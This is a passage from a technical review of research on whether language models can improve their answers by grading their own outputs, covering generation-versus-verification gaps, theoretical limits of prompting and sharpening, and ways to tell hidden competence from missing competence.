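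relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Song and colleagues used base models, which have only been pretrained, to avoid the side effects of post-training. For each question, a model produced 128 answers at a temperature of 0.7 and judged each answer once. The simplest of several kinds of judgement worked much like P(True), using the probability of "Correct" rather than "Incorrect" without any reasoning. In others, the model wrote a short justification and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. They also ran knockout tournaments, in which the model compared answers in pairs.

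The table shows results for the Qwen-2 family on school maths problems, factual questions and small Sudoku puzzles. All figures are percentages or percentage points. The maths column uses scores from 1 to 10, the factual column the probability of "Correct", and the Sudoku column verdicts with written reasoning.

| Model size | Maths: accuracy | Maths: gap | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
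|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves on the maths problems, because the gap was zero or negative with nearly every kind of judgement. But in their figures, the smallest Qwen-2 model gained between 3 and 5 points with three of the four filters based on the probability of "Correct". It gained less than 1 point whenever it had to write a justification, so it may have struggled with the written reasoning rather than with judging.

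The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, at least for some kinds of judgement. When models graded answers from 1 to 10, it rose from about zero to 15% across the Qwen-1.5 family and from 0.4% to 12% across Llama-2. The overall trend is clear, although the 7B Qwen-1.5 model had a smaller relative gap than the 4B one. The ordinary gap showed no such trend, probably because larger models leave fewer errors to remove.

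Song and colleagues then had models judge each other's answers. The gap grew when a larger verifier judged the same generator, and shrank when the same verifier judged a larger generator, because the errors became harder to spot. In self-grading, the generator and verifier are the same model, so a larger model is a better judge, but its errors are also harder to spot.

Different kinds of judgement also caught different errors. For the 1.5B Qwen-2 model, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gained 5.3 points and filtering by score gained 2.8, but keeping only answers that passed both filters gained 7.7. A poor result with one kind of judgement may therefore underestimate what the model can detect.

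### Factual questions

Song and colleagues used 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set. No model gained as much as 1 point, and a few lost 1 or 2. The researchers' explanation is that answering such a question depends only on whether the model has learned the fact, so judging adds very little. How often these facts appeared in training may also matter, since Davidson and colleagues found that factual gaps can appear and disappear with exposure.

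This result can be largely reconciled with the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that P(True) can pick out correct answers to trivia questions, because Song and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, not answers to different questions. Suppose a model always gets half of its questions right and always gets the other half wrong, and every right answer receives a higher P(True) score than every wrong one. Withholding the low-scoring answers could raise its accuracy from 50% to 100% on the questions it answers. But the gap would be zero, because no question has both right and wrong answers to choose between. The result therefore doesn't show that models are unable to detect when they are likely to be wrong about a fact.

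They also used only the probability of "Correct" to judge answers to these factual questions. On the maths problems, this was the least stable way to judge answers, and it gave some medium-sized models negative gaps where written reasoning gave positive ones. Written reasoning might have helped on the factual questions too.

### Sudoku

Sudoku should be an ideal case for self-grading. Solving Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-hard, but checking a completed grid is easy. Song and colleagues used 4-by-4 puzzles, in which every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. A verifier has to check twelve groups of four numbers and confirm that the original clues are unchanged.

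Even so, most models gained nothing. Among the Qwen-2 base models, only the 72B one improved, from 8.8% to 25.8%. If every puzzle were equally hard for that model, the filtering formula implies that it accepted correct grids about 3.6 times as readily as wrong ones. Size alone wasn't enough, since Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points while Llama-3 70B and Llama-2 70B each lost nearly 1.

Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw plenty of maths checking in pretraining but little Sudoku checking. They call their analysis primarily post hoc, meaning it came after they saw the results, and they didn't search the training data to test it. The smaller models may instead have been unable to carry out a long check without mistakes. The prompt may also have misled them if it included the worked check printed with the paper's prompts, which lists the first row of the grid as 4, 3, 1, 2 when it is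 actually 3, 4, 1, 2.

The appeal to complexity theory is weak here. An empty 4-by-4 grid has only 288 correct completions, so a program could solve any of these puzzles by trying them all. Sudoku's NP-hardness concerns grids that grow without limit. The experiment does show that writing a short, explicit checking procedure into the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can judge its own answers.

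### Repeated self-improvement

A developer can train a model on the answers it approved, then repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the school maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate at every model size. When the 7B model filtered answers by the probability it assigned to "Correct", the gap nearly vanished after one round.

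The filtering formula helps explain why. Suppose a model produces two wrong answers to a question, and its verifier always rejects one and always accepts the other. Training on the approved answers removes the first error and reinforces the second. In the next round, the only error left is one the verifier accepts, so t and f are equal and further filtering gains nothing.

The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the 7B model was more likely to get a question right in a few attempts, but less likely to get it right at least once in many attempts. This loss didn't occur when Song and colleagues replaced the model's own verdicts with the true answers, but it did when the much larger 72B model, a stronger but imperfect judge, acted as verifier.

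After one round of training, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than their filtered answers had, because they had also learned to put the answer in the required format. That part of the gain wasn't an improvement in maths, and measuring the gap before any training excludes it.

### Picking the best of four

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 14 models, including versions of Llama, Mixtral and GPT-4, on school maths, trivia, questions that invite misconceptions, and general instructions. Each model produced four answers at a temperature of 0.7 and then picked the best one from a list. Jiang and colleagues compared the score of the chosen answer with the score of one picked at random:

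difference = score of the model's choice − score of a random choice

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating them. Only two of about 55 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, both on trivia: 3.2 points for Llama-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5. The average difference was slightly negative on three of the four tasks. Adding more worked examples or written reasoning to the prompt made little difference for the Llama-2 chat models.

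The experiment measures how much selecting among answers improves the score, which is narrower than the contest between two abilities that wording suggests. This improvement is the difference from a random choice, which has the same expected score as answering once, and it is much like the gap in Song and colleagues' study. A small difference may mean that the model is a poor judge, or that few questions had both right and wrong answers to choose from. Suppose all four answers are right on 70% of questions and wrong on 20%, and the remaining 10% have two of each. A random choice scores 75% and a perfect judge only 80%. Low-temperature sampling makes this problem worse because it makes the four answers more alike.

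The statistics also make the case look stronger than it is. Jiang and colleagues tested whether each result was strong enough to reject the hypothesis of no gain. Failing to reject that hypothesis isn't evidence that it is true, especially when the possible gains are small. The four models they list among the strongest (the two 70B versions of Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) had positive differences in 14 of 15 comparisons. If each sign were a coin toss, at least 14 of 15 would be positive about once in 2,000 tries. The comparisons share questions and related models, so the result is less unlikely than that, but a small real gain is still more plausible than none. Llama-2 7B's loss of 16.9 points on trivia also pulls down the average for that task, which rises from −1.0 to +0.2 without it.

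Five base models appear in both studies. On the school maths problems, all five did better in Song and colleagues' experiment, where they wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict on each answer, than in Jiang and colleagues', where they picked from a list of four. Llama-3 8B gained 2.7 points in the first experiment and lost 3.6 in the second, while Llama-3 70B gained 3.9 and 1.1. Judging answers one at a time may be easier than comparing four at once. However, Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring answers separately and found little difference, so the prompts or the number of samples may explain the gap.

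Their most informative experiment made the wrong answers easier to reject. They replaced each wrong trivia answer with the correct answer to another question, and multiplied or divided the wrong maths answers by 100. The models then chose much better on trivia and somewhat better on maths, so they could evidently tell answers apart, but had trouble with wrong answers that they themselves found plausible.

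Two FLAN models, which were pretrained to fill in missing text rather than only continue it, gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and on the questions about misconceptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the usual next-token training may favour producing answers over judging them, but caution that these two models also differ from the others in training data.

### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues approach the comparison mathematically. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of errors is at least about twice its error rate on a certain judging task. The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the judging task, half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The "judge" is the model's own probability: a text counts as valid if the model gives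 it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake that the judge can make:

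1. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of all errors that it accepts therefore can't exceed the probability that the model produces one of them.
2. The judge rejects a valid text only if its probability is at or below the threshold. The share of valid text that it rejects is at most δ more than the model's total probability below the threshold. Part of that probability falls on errors, and the part that falls on valid texts is at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.
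3. Together, the two shares are at most the model's generation error plus |V|/|E| plus δ. Each kind of text makes up half of the judging task, so the sum of the shares is twice the judging error, which gives the result.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges whether an answer is valid in 20% of the examples, it must give a wrong date at least 39% of the time.

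The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, though Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real, imperfect data to make more errors. The bound is also only useful when δ is small. They argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better by rescaling some of its probabilities. Post-training can make δ larger. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" can avoid all errors, but it is badly calibrated in this sense, so δ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

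The errors in the theorem's judging task are random, whereas self-grading deals with errors the model itself produces. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that judging is easier than producing or that self-grading should work. Suppose a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 30%. That is far above the threshold of 1/364, so the judge accepts it, and the model will also make this error often. The theorem also doesn't cover the verdict a model gives when someone asks whether its answer is correct. For questions with only two options, a related bound replaces the factor of 2 with 1, which removes even the apparent advantage for judging.

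### What newer models have changed

Newer models are much better at producing answers, but their ability to judge their own answers hasn't improved as much. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family and answers from other families. Judging their own answers brought little improvement on any task. Stronger models were less effective at judging their own answers but more effective at judging those of other families. Models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and post-training for reasoning could strengthen this preference.

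The rising relative gap that Song and colleagues found may not conflict with this, because their main results concern base models. When they repeated part of the experiment with post-trained versions, the relative gap no longer rose steadily with size for Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5, although it did for the three Llama-2 chat models. They note that some recent models, such as Llama 3.1, have already undergone a form of self-improvement during post-training, which may leave less to gain from another round.

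Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models could still verify some facts that they couldn't reliably produce. But the researchers supplied the candidate answers, so the models weren't judging their own mistakes.

Training may narrow the gap between producing answers and judging them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better answers did not improve its judging as much, even on the same task. But training it to judge its answers improved those answers about as much as ordinary training did, with more efficient reasoning.

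## What can self-grading not add, even in principle?

Self-grading cannot add a fact about the world that is in neither the model's weights nor its prompt. This limit holds for every model and every wording of the grading request, but it is narrower than it sounds because a model can often work out an answer it has never seen. Most of the other limits researchers have proposed depend on compute, the model's design or its training.

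### The information argument

Suppose a model guesses 481,516 for the unpublished raffle number and is then asked to grade its guess. The grade can depend on the weights, the question, the guess and the random choices made in sampling. None of these is connected to the winning number, so the model would have given the same grade whichever number had won. The guesses it accepts are therefore right one time in a million, as are the guesses it rejects, which means that t equals f in the filtering formula.

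A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes the point general. It says that processing a signal cannot increase the information the signal carries about something else. For self-grading, this means:

information about the fact in the verdict ≤ information about the fact in the weights and prompt

If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left, and more samples, longer reasoning or a second round of grading will not change that. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) applies the same inequality to training, where a model that learns from its own verdicts cannot create information it did not already have.

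Self-grading can help a model somewhat if it has partial information about the answer. The winning number carries about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. If the model has learned that the organisers always choose an even number, it has one of those bits. It can then reject every odd guess, which doubles the accuracy of the guesses it accepts to one in 500,000, but it can do no better than that.

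The argument also assumes that no new information enters the prompt. A search result adds information, and so can the request itself. If a program asks the model to reconsider only when its first answer was wrong, the request reveals that the answer was wrong.

### What extra steps can add

The inequality limits how much information a verdict can carry, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to use that information. Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,633 is prime. The answer follows from the question, so the model lacks no facts. If it answers at once, it may still say "yes" because the number has no small factors. If it then divides by each prime in turn, it finds at the 24th division that 8,633 = 89 × 97 and corrects itself without any new input.

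As with long multiplication, the gain comes from writing out the steps. A model that did the divisions before answering would have been right the first time. Self-grading is one way to get a model to write these steps, but just telling it to work carefully may have the same effect.

Extra steps help only if the model has learned a suitable procedure and can finish it. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, and those rules fit easily into a prompt. But no computer can search all the possible games, so we can't yet work out the answer, even though no information is missing.

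### Sharpening

If self-grading creates no information, its successes need another explanation. Huang and colleagues propose that a model can rate good answers highly but rarely produce them. They use the term "sharpening" for any process that moves probability towards answers the model already rates highly.

A model can fail to produce its most probable answer. Suppose it begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer that starts with "A" has a probability of 20%. After "B", one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Always taking the most likely next token leads to "A" and then to a 20% answer. Sampling several complete answers and keeping the most probable one will usually find the 36% answer.

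Huang and colleagues prove that taking the most likely token at each step is guaranteed to find the most probable answer only when that answer's probability is above 50%. Otherwise, finding it is NP-hard in the worst case, even though calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

Their theorems use the log-probability of an answer as the model's score for it, though the framework also covers verdicts from a grading prompt. One of the training methods they analyse has an exact solution:

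new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

Here ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β allows a larger change. With β = 0.5, the method cubes each probability before rescaling. For the model that gives "Sydney" 73% and "Canberra" 27% as the capital of Australia, this raises Sydney to 95% and cuts Canberra to 5%. Sharpening makes a model more consistent, so it improves accuracy only where the model's most probable answers tend to be right.

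Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable answer. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Compared with always taking the most likely token, it improved every model on at least one task and at least one model on every task, but it made some combinations worse. The researchers give two reasons why drawing more answers sometimes lowered accuracy. Some models were so weak at the task that their probabilities were a poor guide, and in other cases the method favoured short answers, which are more probable but leave out useful reasoning.

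### The coverage condition

Sampling can find a model's favourite answer only if the model produces it often enough. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the model's most probable answer)

If that probability is 10% on half of the questions and 1% on the other half, C is the average of 10 and 100, or 55. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to give its favourite answers directly, failing on no more than a share ε of questions. Huang and colleagues prove that, for the hardest families of models, any method that only draws answers and reads their probabilities needs at least this many samples, up to a constant factor:

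samples ≥ C × log(number of candidate models) / (ε² × (1 + log(C / ε)))

The amount of sampling required therefore grows almost in proportion to C, and halving the permitted failures roughly quadruples it. The simple method of training the model on the most probable of many samples comes close to this minimum.

This coefficient measures coverage of the answer the model rates highest, which may be wrong. If that answer is a popular misconception, good coverage only makes the mistake easier to reinforce.

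Exploration can remove the dependence on C in favourable cases. The method chooses answers whose scores would be informative about others, instead of waiting for random sampling to produce a rare answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a simple model that scores every answer by adding up the same d features. With enough scores, the method can predict which untried answers will score well. The number of samples it needs grows as a fixed power of d, while plain sampling can need a number exponential in d.

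The guarantee requires this kind of shared structure and a best answer that is clearly ahead of the runner-up. Huang and colleagues expect that coverage remains necessary in the worst case. The exploring method still uses the original model's scores as its reward, so it makes the search more efficient but adds no facts.

### An answer with a probability of one in a million

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can in principle produce any answer that fits within its length limit, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. Low coverage therefore means that correct answers take many samples to produce. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, it takes a million samples on average to produce it once. A million samples have a 63% chance of including it, and three million have a 95% chance.

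If only one generated answer in a million is correct, the verifier still has to identify it. A verifier that always accepts the correct answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones will pass about 10,000 wrong answers for every correct one. For half of the accepted answers to be right, it must accept only one wrong answer in a million. If it accepts one in ten million, about 91% of accepted answers will be right.

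Repeated checks could reach such rates if their mistakes were independent. Ten independent checks that each let through a quarter of wrong answers would together let through about one in a million. But a model tends to bring the same misconceptions to every check of an answer, so ten of its checks let through far more wrong answers than ten independent ones would.

One task can be much harder to verify than another with similar coverage. For example, only two six-digit numbers, 109,376 and 890,625, are the last six digits of their own squares, so a random guess at such a number is right about once in 450,000 tries. A model that can multiply reliably could find one by guessing and checking, because a single multiplication shows whether a guess is right. A million random guesses at the raffle number will also probably include the winner, but the model can't tell which guess it is.

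Long answers can take too many samples to find. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 10%, the whole answer has a probability of 1 in 10^50. No computer could draw that many samples, so finding the answer requires a better way to search.

Huang and colleagues found that their models nearly always produced at least one correct answer in 50 tries. But four of their six tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 random guesses would almost always include the right option. The two sets of maths problems are much better evidence that the models could produce correct answers without relying on chance.

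### How a prefix affects attention

A grading request is a prompt, so any limit on what prompts can do also limits self-grading. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) derived one such limit from a transformer's attention layers, which let each position in a text use information from other positions.

A prefix comes before the content that the model has to process. It can be ordinary text or a "soft prompt", a list of trained vectors that don't have to match any words. Prefix-tuning, the most flexible version, uses trained vectors for every layer of the model. It can imitate any text prompt or soft prompt in the same position, so the limits of prefix-tuning also apply to those prompts.

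The derivation has four steps:

1. For each position i in the content, an attention layer calculates a score s_ij for every position j that it can draw on. The score depends on what is at the two positions and on the layer's weights.
2. The layer turns these scores into shares of attention, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_ir) over all positions r).
3. A prefix adds a term to the sum in the denominator. It does not change the scores between content positions.
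4. If position i now gives a share a of its attention to the prefix, its attention to each content position becomes A_ij × (1 − a). Every share shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose a word gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three other words. If a prefix takes half of its attention, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%, and the ratio is still 6 to 3 to 1. The layer's new output is:

new output = a × (vector from the prefix) + (1 − a) × old output

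With a prefix of length one, the added vector always points in the same direction, whatever the content. Longer prefixes can mix several such vectors but cannot change which content positions receive the most attention. Training the weights can change this, because it changes the scores in step 1.

### Sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all of its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Training a prefix of length one instead gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

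Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. Another one-layer model learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. This is a clear case of hidden competence, since the prefix only selected a procedure the model had already learned.

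The researchers then gave two new tasks to a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks. With a prefix of length 12, it learned to sort the digits and add one to each with 93% accuracy, but it got only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it appears (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). A shortage of trainable values does not explain the failure. A four-layer model scored 92% on this counting task when the values were used to adjust its weights through LoRA, a light training method, and 0% when the same number of values formed a prefix.

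These results fit the view that prompts can select and combine skills a model already has but can't add new ones. However, they show only that particular prefixes failed in very small models, and a training run can fail to find a prefix that would work.

The theorem also has two limits that matter for self-grading. First, it applies to a single layer whose inputs stay the same. A prefix changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so attention in later layers can change. Petrov and colleagues show this, though they argue that it has a more limited effect than changing the weights. Second, the theorem does not necessarily cover text that comes after the content, where a grading request usually goes. The tokens of "Is this answer correct?" can attend to the answer in ways that the answer's own tokens did not.

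### Attention in larger models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes do alter attention patterns in larger models. They trained prefixes for Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, removed the attention to the prefix itself, and compared the remaining final-layer pattern with the original. The patterns differed markedly, but the comparison used only one example from each of two datasets.

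They also measured how closely the Qwen model's internal activations matched those of the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.88 with a prefix of length 16, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. Similarity measures attention only indirectly, but these results show that longer prefixes changed the model's processing more.

The finding is compatible with the theorem, because the final layer of a deep model receives inputs that the prefix has already altered. But it makes the theorem a weaker explanation of why prompts fail in practice. Prefix-tuning still did worse than LoRA on three classification tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to competition between the prefix and the question, since a long one can leave too little attention for the other.

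### Prompts that contain the program

A few months after their first result, Petrov, Torr and Bibi published a second that appears to contradict it. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that one attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere, given the right prefix. The sphere is a reasonable choice because many transformers rescale their activations to a fixed length.

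In this construction, the prefix works like a table of examples, each giving a point on the sphere and the function's value there. An input attends most to the examples nearest to it, and the head blends their values into an output. The input's attention to other parts of the content doesn't need to change, so the earlier theorem still holds.

The table can be enormous. In the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the permitted error multiplies the prefix length guaranteed to be enough by 2^378, a 114-digit number, though shorter prefixes may work. Petrov and colleagues also built the "pretrained" weights by hand. In *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that covers both results, Petrov (2025) says it is still an open question whether models trained on internet data have this property.

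*Ask, and it shall be given* goes further, proving that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt, much as one computer can run any program. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that even an attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions if someone constructs a soft prompt for each function.

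An untrained layer has learned nothing, so its capability must come from the prompt. Such a prompt supplies what the model lacks, like the French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues would not count as a reasonable prompt for testing translation. The universality theorems therefore show how much a well-informed author could put into a prompt. They give little reason to expect much from self-grading, because asking "Is this answer correct?" does not supply what the model lacks.

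Not every transformer has this flexibility, which depends on the model's weights and design. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates an earlier theorem that, for each of certain single-layer transformers, there are two inputs for which no prefix of any length can make the model give both desired outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that other single-layer transformers are universal but may need an exponentially long soft prompt to memorise a set of examples.

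### Limits on ordinary text

The number of possible text prompts sets a further limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000^10 prompts of ten tokens and 50,000^100 possible answers of 100 tokens. If a model always gives its most likely answer, each prompt leads to one answer, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit that also covers random sampling.

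Nearly all of those unreachable answers are gibberish, so we can infer little from the result about useful ones. It does rule out recovering a long random password from a short instruction, but so does the information argument. It puts no real limit on verdicts, since there are only two possible ones, "correct" and "incorrect".

Yu and colleagues prove two other results that depend on how transformers work. First, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers to a required accuracy, even if the prompt's length can grow as a fixed power of the answers' length. Second, when a prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same response to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. This resembles the competition for attention that Wang and colleagues describe. The theorem does not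 establish how long a prompt must be for this to happen in any particular commercial model.

They also show that deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A long, unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that no good enough prompt exists.

### A Bayesian account

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the limits of prompts without relying on attention. They treat a well-trained model as an approximation to an ideal predictor that has seen many tasks and has to infer which one it now faces. The prompt is its evidence, and Bayes' rule says how the evidence changes its beliefs:

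probability of a task given the prompt ∝ probability of the prompt under that task × prior probability of the task

The right evidence in a prompt can raise a task's probability even if pretraining gave the task a tiny prior probability, but not if that prior was zero. If a task starts at one in a trillion and each example in the prompt doubles its odds, its probability is about one half after 40 examples.

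Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin tosses. They trained small networks on sequences from many coins, whose chances of landing heads were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then tried to adapt them to one coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions as good as possible, but none of the 64 possible prompts of six tosses did, because six tosses are weak evidence of a coin's bias. After one head and five tails, for example, an ideal predictor still puts the chance of heads at 25%.

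No prefix worked for a mixture of two coins, where each sequence came from a coin with either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads and the network had to work out which. Evidence tends to narrow a predictor's beliefs to a single value, and a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails only suggests a fair coin, which is neither of the two. Lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors did not help, but retraining the weights did. The networks had seen both kinds of coin in training, so a prompt can fail even when every part of a task is familiar.

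Genewein and colleagues also expect prompts to fail on "novel atomic" tasks, which have no prior probability and require behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture. Predicting flips of a coin with a 37% chance of heads isn't a novel task for a network trained on coins with all kinds of biases, even if it never saw that exact bias. They admit that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially novel for a frontier model, because its pretraining tasks are known only indirectly and it can carry out sophisticated procedures. For a theoretical predictor that gives some prior probability to every computable pattern, no computable task would be novel, though the predictor might need extremely long prompts.

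The account also explains why a model's own text is a poor substitute for evidence. Suppose the ideal predictor for random coins generates a toss, reads it back as if it were real, and repeats. Its first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, but each result makes the same result more likely next time. After thousands of tosses, it will be almost certain about the coin's chance of heads, but it could equally well have settled on any value from 0% to 100%. It becomes confident without learning anything about a real coin. Written reasoning can still help a model that has more to compute, but this predictor had already drawn every conclusion its evidence allowed.

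### Theorems, architecture and experiments

| Proposed limit | Basis | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict cannot carry facts missing from the weights and prompt | Theorem | Any model that receives no new input |
| The cost of sharpening grows with the coverage coefficient | Theorem about the worst case | Methods that only draw answers and read their probabilities |
| Short text prompts cannot reach every long answer | Theorem, by counting | Any model with fixed weights |
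| A prefix cannot change relative attention over the content | Theorem that depends on architecture | One standard attention layer with unchanged inputs |
| Very long prompts drown out the question | Theorem that depends on architecture, with some experimental support | Transformers, at lengths that vary between models |
| Prompts cannot teach a substantially new task | Theorem for an ideal Bayesian predictor, experiments for real models | Small networks so far, and hard to define for frontier models |

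Only the information argument can show that self-grading cannot add the answer to a particular question, and using it requires knowing what the weights contain. This is easy to know for the raffle number, but not for most questions that a model gets wrong.

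## How can hidden competence be told from missing competence?

A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the capability or may only have failed to show it. Researchers have five main ways to find out which, listed here in order of increasing access to the model. Anyone who can send the model text can try better prompts or draw many samples. Forcing a choice between fixed replies by comparing their scores requires access to the model's logits. Probes require its internal activations, and light fine-tuning requires permission to change its weights. Methods that use more access can uncover competence that simpler tests miss. But probes and fine-tuning also add outside information, usually labelled examples, which makes it harder to tell what the original model could do.

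### Better prompts

The disputes over GPT-3 showed that success with a new prompt is stronger evidence of competence than failure is of its absence. When a model succeeds, the hard part is deciding how much of the answer the prompt supplied.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open-weight models factual questions, started each model's reply with the first token of the right answer, and let the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

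Giving a model the first token of the correct answer narrows the options, so a correct completion doesn't prove the model had learned the fact. Someone who knows only a list of American presidents could complete "Roo" without knowing anything about Roosevelt. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, which is hard to explain if they had no trace of the fact. When the models reasoned first, they could also correct most of the errors that the token had corrected. But trying different first characters without the answer key helped little, because the models preferred their own wrong openings.

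### Many samples

If a model gives a correct answer more often than it would by guessing, the answer must have some real support in the model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that as long as a model occasionally produces correct answers, reinforcement learning on those answers can make its recall of them reliable without adding new facts.

If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, the model probably gives correct answers a total probability below 0.3%, since a higher probability would produce at least one correct answer at least 95% of the time. Best-of-N sampling is then nearly useless for that question. But the fact may still be in the weights, because a model may recognise an answer that it almost never produces.

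### Forced choice and logit margins

In a forced choice, such as a multiple-choice question, the tester allows only a few replies and takes the one with the highest score. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reverse questions, such as which band played its first gig at a certain club, than on direct questions about the same facts. When they offered four options, the disadvantage disappeared. The models could recognise answers that they couldn't recall, although a multiple-choice question supplies the right answer along with three wrong ones.

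With two permitted replies, the tester can also measure how far apart their scores are:

logit margin = score of YES − score of NO

Suppose a model gives correct statements margins of about 6 and incorrect ones margins of about 4. Every margin is above zero, so a forced choice always produces YES, and the model scores 50% on a balanced test. Moving the threshold from 0 to 5 would make nearly all of its verdicts right. A high AUROC for the margin shows that the scores contain useful information even if the verdicts don't. If the AUROC is low, these two scores don't contain that information, but it may be elsewhere in the activations, or the model may need to write out some steps first.

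Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real case much like this one. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a reversed claim or two swapped names. The model answered YES to all 1,200.

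The model's margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, but all of them were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their test, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked just as well and required no labels, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

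Four worked examples in the prompt also gave 81% accuracy. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly onto the original threshold but barely changed the AUROC (from 0.880 to 0.893). This supports the idea from Kadavath and colleagues' work on P(True) that examples mainly teach a model how to use the scale. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90%. A better threshold can't explain this gain, so the extra computation probably helped.

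Much of the apparent sensitivity to a prompt's wording may also come from the threshold. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different wordings, answer words and option orders, for 90 combinations in all. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUROC changed much less.

The exception was a set of prompts that asked for arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one of these prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03. It distinguished almost all of the valid conclusions from the invalid ones but swapped the letters. Changing the decision threshold can't fix this error, but reversing every verdict would.

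### Probes and three kinds of failure

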